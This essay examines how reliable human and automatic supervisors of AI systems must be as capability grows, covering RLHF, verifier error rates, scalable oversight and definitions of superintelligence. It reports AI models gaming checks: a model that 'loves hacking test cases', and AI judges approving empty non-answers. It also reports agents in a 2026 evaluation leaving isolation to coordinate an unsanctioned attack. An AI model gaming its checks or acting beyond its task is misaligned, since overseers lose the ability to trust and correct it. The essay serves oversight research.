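# How Reliable a Supervisor Must Be as AI Moves Beyond Human Level

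## How AI systems are supervised, and why human judgement runs out

Developers build modern AI systems that can produce many different outputs, then adjust them toward the outputs they judge to be good, rather than writing out rules for how the systems should behave. The supervisor is whoever or whatever judges the outputs, which can be a person, a computer program, another AI system, or some combination. Supervisors make mistakes, and a system that learns from their judgements can learn the mistakes too.

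### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which generate text and code and can take actions once developers connect them to other software. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of these models into three steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers that people have written or selected. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, usually ones it has produced itself and someone has judged. The supervisor matters most in preference training, because the model is no longer copying human work and can arrive at answers that no human wrote.

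The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, described it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as showing a person some samples, asking which one they prefer, and using the answer as the training signal.

The language model receives an instruction *x* and writes two answers, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer *y* a numerical score, *r(x, y)*, and its training pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The reward model then replaces the person as judge. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.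 Huang and colleagues write the goal as maximising the average of *r(x, y)* − *βD*, where *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its fine-tuned starting point and *β* sets how heavily that drift is penalised.

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not, or it depends on whether a piece of code passes a set of tests. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that researchers introduced such checks partly to prevent reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field, points out that the method works only where someone can verify an output objectively, and that even there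 the check usually captures a small part of what people mean by quality. Because a program that can confirm a proof is much less useful for judging whether advice was kind or a research plan sensible, developers still rely on human preferences for such work, or on a further AI model that judges answers against written principles.

### A system learns what its supervisor approves

The term *r* in the formula above stands for the supervisor's verdict, and no other term stands for actual quality. Training therefore improves the system where the verdict matches actual quality, but still follows the verdict where it doesn't. Huang and colleagues describe a hidden assumption in the usual mathematics, that the human preference data and the reward function the model learns from it are perfect. They expect this assumption to fail when tasks become too complex for experts to label reliably, and when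 the model is so capable that experts cannot spot the flaws in its answers.

Automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue or flattery, but they can also approve bad work, because code can pass a test without properly doing the job the test was meant to check. Looking back on 2025 in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, "loves hacking test cases", which means getting code past tests in this way.

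In the 2023 interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, podcast host Daniel Filan raised the concern that RLHF cannot distinguish right answers from ones that merely sound good to the human judge. He added that an AI assistant helping the judge might also learn to write criticisms that only sound good. Leike called the concern valid and said researchers would have to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

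A model can become harder for people to judge even when its training signal is flawless. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported an experiment from his time at OpenAI in which a sound automatic check rewarded a model only for solving grade-school mathematics problems correctly. As training went on, people became worse at telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to give the human judges a 45-second limit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to harder work.

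### Supervision in training and approval in use

People also judge AI outputs to decide whether to approve them, which is easily confused with judging them for training. An engineer might decide whether to accept an AI system's change to a program, or an official might decide whether to let an AI agent send a payment. Such a decision applies to one output and doesn't change the system unless the developer later uses it in training. The same judge can do both jobs. Leike notes that developers use their models as reward models during training and as monitors that read a system's traffic after release.

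When a supervisor mistakenly approves an action while the system is in use, one bad action goes through, and it may be irreversible. In training, a mistaken approval is one signal among many thousands and may have little lasting effect. But if the supervisor keeps making the same mistake, the system may learn a habit that appears wherever it runs.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes approval in use as monitoring agents in real time and overriding them where necessary, and questions whether people can do this well when agents work at superhuman speed and in large numbers. Emergency switches and rollbacks are little help once an agent has done something irreversible. Laws and company rules that require human sign-off do not fix these problems by themselves. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that such rules can give false assurance if the reviewers cannot do the checking.

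### Rising capability and flat evaluation

In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrated why this gets worse with a simple graph of AI progress against task difficulty. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with it. He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where the two lines cross. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a version of the graph from another of his talks and uses it as the starting point for a two-phase plan, with one phase for models moderately ahead of people and one for superintelligence.

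The graph is a sketch with no units or underlying data. There is now plenty of evidence for the rising line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. The flat line is based on the observation that people do not become much better judges from one year to the next.

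People's ability to judge AI's work can be high even though it stays flat as AI improves. Leike's work relies on the principle that judging something is usually easier than producing it. Sports fans can tell who is playing well without being able to play, and buyers can choose a good phone without being able to build one. So people should still be able to judge AI's work somewhat beyond the level of human performance, though how far beyond will vary a great deal from field to field. In chess there is no limit, because anyone who knows the rules can see who won, however deep the strategy. Economic policy is close to the other extreme. Leike was unsure that anyone has a good way of telling which policies are good even now.

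By 2024 he preferred to describe the problem in terms of hard tasks rather than smart machines. The supervisor faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. The question has a true answer, but the supervisor cannot look it up.

### A program too long to read

An engineer who approves changes to a company's payment software might be able to read ten a day carefully. Her colleagues submit about that many until AI agents take over writing the code.

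*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) gives a small model of code review in which the reviewer's capacity is fixed. The share of changes she reads is her capacity divided by output, so it falls as output grows. Suppose one change in twenty contains a serious flaw and she notices four in five of the flaws in the changes she reads.

| Changes per day | Share she reads | Flawed changes | Flaws caught | Flaws missed |
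|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

She works equally hard and equally well in every row. Gholinejad, who has also released a tool meant to address the problem, designed the model for changes that rest on outdated knowledge of a project, and he presents it as a model, not a measurement. It also assumes that her chance of noticing a flaw in a change she reads stays constant, which is generous because the code may also become too intricate for her to follow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says human supervision can fail either because the agent acts faster than a person can review or because it works outside the reviewer's expertise. More reviewers would help with speed but would do little about a flaw that none of them can see.

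There are signs that reviewers are already struggling to keep up with the volume of code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor nearly tripled the amount of code they submitted. Throughout that period, about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement received a formal human review. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use. Comments are a loose measure of attention, since cleaner code would also draw fewer of them, and AI companies may review code differently from open-source projects. Still, the pattern fits the view of Bodkin and colleagues that volume alone threatens to overwhelm human oversight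 long before AI writes anything an expert could not understand.

The pressure is greater inside Anthropic, which reports that by May 2026 its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was merging, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes first. When Anthropic ran this reviewer over its past code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Those bugs had already got past some very good engineers, so catching a third is a real gain, though the reviewer would still have missed the other two-thirds.

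### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a supervisor judge work that is too hard to judge unaided, usually with assistance from AI. Early definitions focused on making the most of limited human attention, while later ones focus on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

The simplest aid for an engineer with too much code to read is a second model that points to a suspected bug. Checking one suspicious line is far easier than finding it among thousands. Leike described a trial at OpenAI in which researchers trained a critic model on code that people had deliberately put bugs into. The critic became clearly better at finding such bugs. When people used its criticisms to decide whether a program was correct, their accuracy rose on average, but by too little to rule out chance. More elaborate proposals have AI systems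 argue against each other in front of a judge, or use a system that people have already checked to help them supervise a harder task. All these methods rely on an assistant that may itself be unreliable, and in his 2023 talk Leike called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem.

How urgent this is depends on the task, because AI in late 2026 is well beyond experts in some domains and uneven in others. In one Anthropic test, the task is to make a small training program run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, while by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was averaging a speed-up of about 52 times. In June, Anthropic reported that its models still had large gaps in their judgement about which goals to pursue.

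In January Leike could still write that alignment was "on easy mode", because people were able to read and understand what the models produced. But some people already read little of what they could. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Training has produced useful systems even though every supervisor has made mistakes, so some mistakes must be tolerable. Which mistakes are tolerable, and does that change as the system goes from somewhat better than the people judging it to far better?

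## Bounded superhuman systems and superintelligence

A bounded superhuman system is an AI that outperforms people by a limited margin or within a limited range of tasks. The term is not standard, and authors write "slightly", "narrowly" or "generally" superhuman and mean somewhat different things by each. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best people in nearly every domain, including judging and persuading. This term is older and more settled, although people who use it disagree about how far ahead a system has to be.

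### Where authors draw the line

Sang and colleagues describe a two-phase roadmap, which they credit to OpenAI, based on what people can still supervise. In the first phase, developers build a "general superhuman model" that outperforms people across a broad range of tasks. The capability gap is not yet vast, so people can still act as weak supervisors, meaning judges who are less able than the system but whose verdicts are informative enough to train it. Sang and colleagues would strengthen those verdicts by pooling several supervisors and giving them AI assistants. In the second phase, the system moves "several orders of magnitude" beyond the human level, and people contribute less and less even with strong assistants. An AI model that people have already trained to act as they intend would then take over the judging.

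No measurement supports either level, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten and there is no agreed unit of intelligence to multiply. In the roadmap, human supervision also fades to insignificance at about the level of the general superhuman model, so the first phase covers progress up to that level more than any long period at it.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) sets a lower first target, a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." The company planned to build this system and then use vast computing power to scale up the work of aligning superintelligence. In a footnote, OpenAI said it used the term "superintelligence" instead of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to stress a much higher level of capability. AGI usually means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The company also stated that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI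 systems much smarter than themselves.

Later that year, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), also from OpenAI, used a single label, "superhuman models", for systems that people can supervise only weakly. Its example is an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run or did what the user wanted.

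Ajeya Cotra had set a much lower bar in 2021, when she urged researchers to practise on "narrowly superhuman" models. A model qualified if it had the potential to outperform a particular group of people, chosen by the researcher, at a particular task. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, might have been able to give better health advice than strangers on the internet, though not better than doctors. If those strangers supervised it, doctors could check how well they had done.

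Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute outlined in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* how a developer might argue that a "slightly superhuman" research system is safe. They don't quantify "slightly", but they describe the system's work as answering AI research questions that would take people five to fifteen days, and they assume that the system is not "extremely" superhuman.

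Google DeepMind has the most detailed scale. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on performance and generality. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's writing is compared only with that of literate people. Morris and colleagues call a system "artificial superintelligence" only if it is both superhuman and general. Its rating depends on its minimum performance over most tasks, and it may be much better at some of them.

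The highest level of this scale has no upper limit. It includes both an AI slightly better than the best person alive and one far better than any person, and these are the two cases a supervisor most needs to tell apart.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, try to separate AGI from superintelligence mathematically. If *U* is the quality of a solution, *A* the AI, *H* a human and *x* a task, an AGI satisfies *U(A(x))* ≥ *U(H(x))* for every task, while a superintelligence satisfies *U(A(x))* ≫ *U(H(x))*, where ≫ means "much greater than". They call ≫ the core of their definition but concede that they cannot define it for capability, because a superintelligence's capability would lie outside the human range. They instead compare what a system has learned, which may be measurable, with what it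 can be relied on to do.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition also depends on an unmeasured margin. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead raises the standard of comparison, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the 2023 ladder, which compared systems with individuals. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* similarly describes intellectual feats beyond any person or group of people.

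Suppose a laboratory built an AI only slightly better than the best living specialist at every mental task. Morris and colleagues would have to call it a superintelligence. Kim and colleagues would call it AGI, and Sang and colleagues would put it in their first phase. Bostrom's definition excludes it because it requires performance "greatly" above the human level. Genewein and colleagues might exclude it too, since a large organisation of specialists could still outdo it. Two people who disagree about whether superintelligence needs a new kind of supervisor may therefore have different systems in mind.

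### Breadth, gap and reach

Much of the confusion comes from treating three quantities as one. Breadth is the range of tasks a system does well. The capability gap is how much better it does them than its supervisor. Reach is how much it can change in the world, given its speed, its access to tools and money, and the number of copies running. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, 2023) combines all three in one sentence, describing a possible AI that exceeds expert skill in most domains and carries out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations.

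Other authors separate some of these properties. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from performance and generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises them for making this explicit, but notes that the link between human percentiles and levels needs further specification. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and locates the danger where all three are high. Autonomy is similar to reach but not the same. An AI that needs an official's signature before it can act has little autonomy, but it can still move a great deal of money if the official signs whatever arrives.

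Breadth comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, discuss the ladder's two dimensions and propose their own levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues allow only "narrow" or "general", and argue that five levels based on the number and diversity of mastered tasks would describe agents better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that generality alone does not transform a society, because a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt complementary inventions.

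In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. For example, an AI that was superhuman at breaking into computers would be very dangerous even if it was mediocre at everything else.

Each quantity makes supervision harder in a different way. Greater breadth calls for more kinds of expertise. A wider gap means the supervisor cannot follow some of the work even with time to spare, and greater reach makes a mistaken approval more harmful. Four cases show how independently the three can vary.

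| Case | Breadth | Gap | Reach | What people can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Vast | Almost none | Who won |
| AI that writes computer-checked proofs | Mathematics | Beyond experts on some problems | Small | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Large team of near-human agents | Wide | Small for each agent | Very large | Each piece of work, but not all of it |
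| Far superhuman adviser | Nearly everything | Vast | Whatever its listeners do | Only the answers they can check |

### A chess engine and a proof checker

Morris and colleagues list the chess program Stockfish as a superhuman narrow AI. It far outplays every human, but it is a bounded system because it plays only one game. Leike noted that the results of chess games are easy to judge. Individual moves are much harder to judge, even for a grandmaster, because a strong engine's best move can look pointless for a long time. A supervisor who judges Stockfish's moves must therefore be at least an expert, while one who judges only its results just needs to know the rules.

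AI-written mathematics in autumn 2026 is a harder version of the same case, because the work matters and the people checking it often lack the expertise to judge it. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can check each step against fixed rules. This check is almost perfectly reliable, even when the proof's author is far more capable than any mathematician. However, the program cannot check whether the formal statement being proved matches what people meant.

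A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to read the formal statement to know which theorem was proved. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the same thing can happen with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Both results could fairly be headlined "Navier–Stokes blows up," but they are different theorems.

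A careless formal statement can also be trivially true because it covers no cases. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem about all numbers above five, but mistakenly writes a formal version that covers only numbers above five and below three. No such numbers exist, so the checker will accept a proof of the statement, but that proof doesn't establish the intended theorem.

Even so, the checker has taken over far more of the work than it leaves to people. The statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, and it does not get longer when the author is more capable. In 2025, Kim and colleagues gave an example of hopeless supervision in which a mediocre mathematician oversees an AI that claims a novel proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis arrived in November 2026. If such a proof were written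 in formal form, their mathematician would still have to understand the statement but could leave the argument to the checker.

The gap matters again once the AI chooses the problems and invents the definitions, because the statements may then be as hard to understand as the proofs. It also matters when nobody can state the goal formally. A checker could confirm that the million lines of code that worried Burns and colleagues meet a specification. People would still have to judge whether the specification captures what the user wanted, and for a large program the specification may itself be long.

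### A team of agents and an adviser

A group of agents, each at roughly human level, can together perform well beyond that level. Genewein and colleagues include large collectives of agents among four possible routes to superintelligence, and Bostrom counted collective superintelligence as one form of superintelligence. A supervisor might be able to judge any single agent's work without knowing what the team as a whole is doing.

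In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Pachocki writes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task. Someone reading one agent's log would have seen only a small part of this. Whether such a team is a bounded system depends on whether one measures each agent or the whole team, and the definitions rarely specify which.

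The opposite case is an adviser that is far superhuman but can only answer questions, so the gap is vast and its reach is apparently small. Buhl and colleagues include a milder version in their plan. One copy of their research system talks to developers but cannot run code, so it can affect the world only by persuading people. The developers log its conversations and watch for attempts at manipulation. Another copy does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

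Their case that this arrangement can tolerate some errors draws on all three quantities. The questions stay within AI research and exclude value judgements, both copies have limited means of acting, and the system is not extremely superhuman. The last assumption supports the second, because an adviser only slightly cleverer than its listeners can achieve little through persuasion. One that persuades far better than any human could achieve much more, and might persuade everyone involved, including the developers reading the logs. Limits on reach that depend on keeping people in the loop are therefore likely to weaken as the gap in ability grows, while an offline data centre limits reach physically.

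Courts have already dealt with a small gap of this kind. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this division between advising and deciding holds while the gap is modest, because judges can still think the case through themselves.

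### When independent checks fail together

Rost's paper is about institutions, but it contains the most developed account of how a larger capability gap might change the nature of supervision. He calls a difference in ability bounded when overseers can still evaluate the body they oversee, and radical when they no longer can. His "bounded superintelligent authority" has a bounded legal mandate but a radical capability gap, so it is not a bounded superhuman system.

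A central bank shows how oversight works across a bounded gap in expertise. The bank publishes minutes, its officials testify before the legislature, and politicians can replace its leaders. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but legislators have staff economists and can see whether inflation is on target. Legislators can make up for obscure minutes with hard questioning, and politicians can still threaten to replace the bank's leaders if the questioning is feeble.

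Rost argues that these checks all weaken together across a radical gap. Overseers cannot follow the published reasoning, judge the quality of the testimony, or be sure that the system won't evade their sanctions. All the checks relied on the overseers' ability to evaluate performance, and nobody noticed this dependence because overseers had always had that ability.

Suppose, for illustration, that three checks each miss one bad decision in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one bad decision in a thousand gets past all three. If one shared blind spot causes every miss, one in ten gets past, the same as with a single check.

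Part of Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He calls a gap radical once it degrades oversight that worked under a bounded one, so that oversight could hardly survive a radical gap. His substantial claim is that the failures coincide, and he supports it by analyzing what each check depends on, not with an observed case. He also rejects the objection that a framework taken from democratic theory was bound to give a negative result for a machine beyond human understanding, because the framework gives mixed results for existing institutions. But those institutions all involve bounded gaps, so they are weak evidence about the results it would give for a radical one.

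He accepts that his assessment would change substantially if people cannot follow the system's reasoning only because they lack the tools to inspect it, since better tools could then fix the problem. His analysis also assumes a single superintelligent system, and several that check one another might behave differently.

### Is there a threshold?

Rost says there is no sharp threshold between bounded and radical, and Genewein and colleagues place AGI and superintelligence on a continuum. There are good reasons to expect gradual change. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, partly because large sudden jumps are rare in the history of technology. Abilities also pass the human level one at a time, as when AI far surpassed people at chess decades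 before it could write a decent essay.

Gradual growth can be fast. The DeepMind assumption is about progress relative to those inputs rather than to time, so if AI systems multiply the research effort, capabilities could rise sharply within a few months while the assumption still holds.

An AI system can also outgrow its safeguards gradually, without a sudden jump in capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the gap at time *t* as *G(t)* = *C*<sub>AI</sub>*(t)* − *C*<sub>control</sub>*(t)*, the capability of the AI minus the capability of the measures that control it. The gap rises whenever the AI's capability grows faster than that of the controls. Suppose the controls start at 10 on a common scale and gain 1 a year, while the AI starts at 8 and gains 2. The gap is −2 at the start, zero after two years and 3 after five. The paper cautions that a rising gap does not by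 itself show that the gap is large or that control will fail. Controls that start with a wide margin may stay adequate for a long time.

The model's weak point is its common scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to its ladder, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Pachocki expects AI's capability to become harder to measure precisely as it surpasses more human abilities. A developer may know that *G* is rising without knowing whether it has reached zero.

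The main benefit of gradual change for supervision is that developers can test a method of oversight on each new system and fix the method's flaws before the next system arrives. DeepMind's researchers value continuity for this reason. A supervisor also won't become useless for every task at once. The same engineer might be a good judge of an AI's bug fixes but a poor judge of its plan for rebuilding the whole program, so developers could keep her reviewing bug fixes and stop relying on her to judge the plan.

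But these tests work only while somebody can recognise a failure. To measure how often a supervisor errs, developers need questions whose answers they already know, and in areas without a proof checker or a rulebook, such questions become scarcer as the system surpasses human ability. If people report fewer errors, the system may be making fewer, or people may have stopped noticing them.

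## What it means for a supervisor to be reliable

A supervisor's accuracy is the share of its judgements that are right. If 99 of every 100 changes to a program are sound, a reviewer who approves every change without reading it is 99% accurate but misses every faulty one. To know whether a supervisor is reliable enough, a developer also needs to know whether it tends to approve bad work or reject good work, what its errors depend on, and how often the system produces outputs that trigger them.

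### False approval and false rejection

A supervisor's false-approval rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, and its false-rejection rate is the share of good outputs that it refuses. A supervisor that approves everything has a false-approval rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of zero. Researchers who study automatic checkers usually call false approvals "false positives" and false rejections "false negatives".

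Suppose a supervisor approves 90% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones, and judges an AI's work on two tasks. The first is fixing routine bugs, where half of the AI's attempts are good. The second is fixing a bug that nobody has yet been able to fix, where 1% of the AI's attempts are good. For every 1,000 attempts at each task, the results are as follows.

| | Routine fixes | Hard bug |
|---|---|---|
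| Good attempts | 500 | 10 |
| Bad attempts | 500 | 990 |
| Good attempts approved | 450 | 9 |
| Bad attempts approved | 25 | 49.5 |
| Share of approved attempts that are good | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Supervisor's accuracy | 92.5% | about 95% |

The supervisor is slightly more accurate on the hard bug than on routine fixes, because nearly all the attempts are bad and it rejects most bad attempts. Yet about 85% of the attempts it approves for the hard bug are bad. To make these approvals as trustworthy as those for routine fixes, it would have to cut its false-approval rate from 5% to about 0.05%, or one bad attempt in 2,000. Eliminating false rejections would raise the share of good work among approved attempts only from 15.4% to 16.8%.

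When somebody acts on each approval, a supervisor must give fewer false approvals on harder tasks, because the share of good attempts can fall quickly as a task gets harder. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a library of automatically checked puzzles, reports that moving from easy to hard settings cut the score of o3-mini, an OpenAI model of the time, by 71.9% on code tasks. Newer models can do harder tasks, but good attempts are still rare near the limit of their ability.

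Real checkers tend to err in one direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of the errors that automatic checkers make when used to train language models. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with an answer key rarely approve a wrong answer, but they reject roughly 7% to 14% of right ones, for instance because the model wrote "0.5" and the key has "1/2". AI judges and software tests more often err by approving wrong answers. On one standard set of mathematics problems, an AI judge approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones.

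### The supervisor's error rate and the system's

The system error rate, ε, is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong. In the example, ε is 50% on one task and 99% on the other, while the supervisor's two error rates stay the same. Training changes ε, but the supervisor's error rate alone does not determine the final value of ε.

In an arithmetic study described below, a checker approved a random half of all wrong answers, yet the model it trained still answered 82.2% of new problems correctly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) used a checker that never rejected a correct answer, but the model ended up getting only 2.2% right.

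Moya and colleagues gave a small model the task of replacing a string of digits according to given rules, and the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so the checker would approve an answer copied from the hint. After training, it approved 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions. But they had first taught the model a mixture of behaviours in which 30% of the examples were wrong answers that the checker would accept. The result therefore shows how far such a habit can spread once a model has it, but not how often one develops on its own.

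### What an error depends on

A random error does not depend on any feature of the output other than whether it is good or bad. A reviewer whose finger slips on one judgement in ten makes random errors, and repeating each judgement removes most of them. If she judges the same output three times and goes with the majority, she is wrong 2.8% of the time. With nine judgements, she is wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

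A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the output. If the reviewer wrongly believes that an encryption routine is safe, she will approve it on all nine readings. The AI can also learn that outputs using this routine get approved.

A supervisor's average and worst-case error rates can differ enormously. The average depends on the outputs in the test set, while the worst case is the error rate on the outputs that fool the supervisor most. Gupta and Joshi report an attack in which researchers gave AI judges a single symbol or an empty opening phrase in place of an answer. Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, approved 80.6% of these non-answers on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved 6.0%. An average may be enough where many small mistakes merely add up, but a system in training can shift toward the outputs that fool the supervisor most, because those get approval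 most easily.

Errors can also be independent or correlated. Two supervisors' errors are independent if a mistake by one on an output doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Otherwise their errors are correlated, as they were for the three checks that shared a blind spot and often are for AI judges. One supervisor's errors can be correlated across outputs too. For example, a misprint in an answer key makes a checker wrong about every attempt at that question.

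### The predicted change of regime at J = 0

A number called *J*, or Youden's index, combines the two error rates. Let *a* be the false-approval rate and *b* the false-rejection rate. A good output wins approval with probability 1 − *b*, and a bad output with probability *a*. *J* is the difference between them:

*J* = (1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

A perfect supervisor has a *J* of 1. A supervisor who tosses a coin has a *J* of 0, and so does one who approves everything, because *a* is then 1 and *b* is 0. A supervisor with a negative *J* is more likely to approve a bad output than a good one. The supervisor in the two-task example has a *J* of 0.85 on both tasks.

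Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the sign of *J* determines whether training improves or ruins a model. They analyse Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Good answers score 1 − *b* on average and bad answers score *a*. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the checker's general leniency or severity but leaves the difference of *J* between good and bad answers. It then divides by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, so good answers end up ahead by *J*/σ.

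In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad, the system error rate changes over time as

dε/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) ε²(1 − ε)²

where η is the size of each training step. Every term on the right apart from *J* is positive as long as the model gives both good and bad answers. If *J* is above zero, ε falls toward zero. If *J* is zero, there is no systematic change, and if *J* is below zero, ε rises until nearly every answer is wrong. The size of *J* affects only the speed. A checker with a *J* of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one to reach the same place, a result Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate".

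According to this equation, a supervisor too unreliable to approve work on a task may still be able to train a system to do it. On the hard bug, 85% of the approved attempts are bad, but a good attempt is still 18 times as likely to be approved as a bad one, so training would slowly make good attempts more common. Progress would be very slow at first, since the equation gives a rate of improvement about 300 times lower with ε at 99% than at 50%. If the AI never produced a good attempt, training would have nothing to reinforce.

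### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which they trained to write Python programs. They treated a test suite's results as correct and randomly flipped some of them before using them as rewards. The model trained on 10,239 problems, with eight attempts at each, for 1,410 steps. The table shows its first-attempt success rate on 594 separate problems, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved about 12.8% of them.

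| *J* | False approvals | False rejections | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the prediction well. A checker that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, while one that slightly favored incorrect programs over correct ones destroyed almost all of the model's ability.

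The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 show that false approvals hurt training more than false rejections here. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formula for the last stage of training, but that formula predicts faster progress when there are no false rejections, which is the opposite of what happened. The σ in their main equation explains the difference better. When a model gets about 13% of problems right, a strict checker approves very little, so scores vary less and each correct program stands out more. At the same *J*, the equation then predicts slightly more than twice as fast progress with the strict checker as with the lenient one.

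The claim that noise doesn't affect the final result has weaker support. Every model trained on noisy verdicts was still behind the cleanly trained model when the experiment stopped, and Rad and colleagues do not say whether longer training would have closed the gap. They also switched off the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Their analysis shows that with the penalty on, training settles at an intermediate error rate that depends on *J*, so a less reliable checker would leave a worse model however long training went on.

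### Errors that a system can learn to exploit

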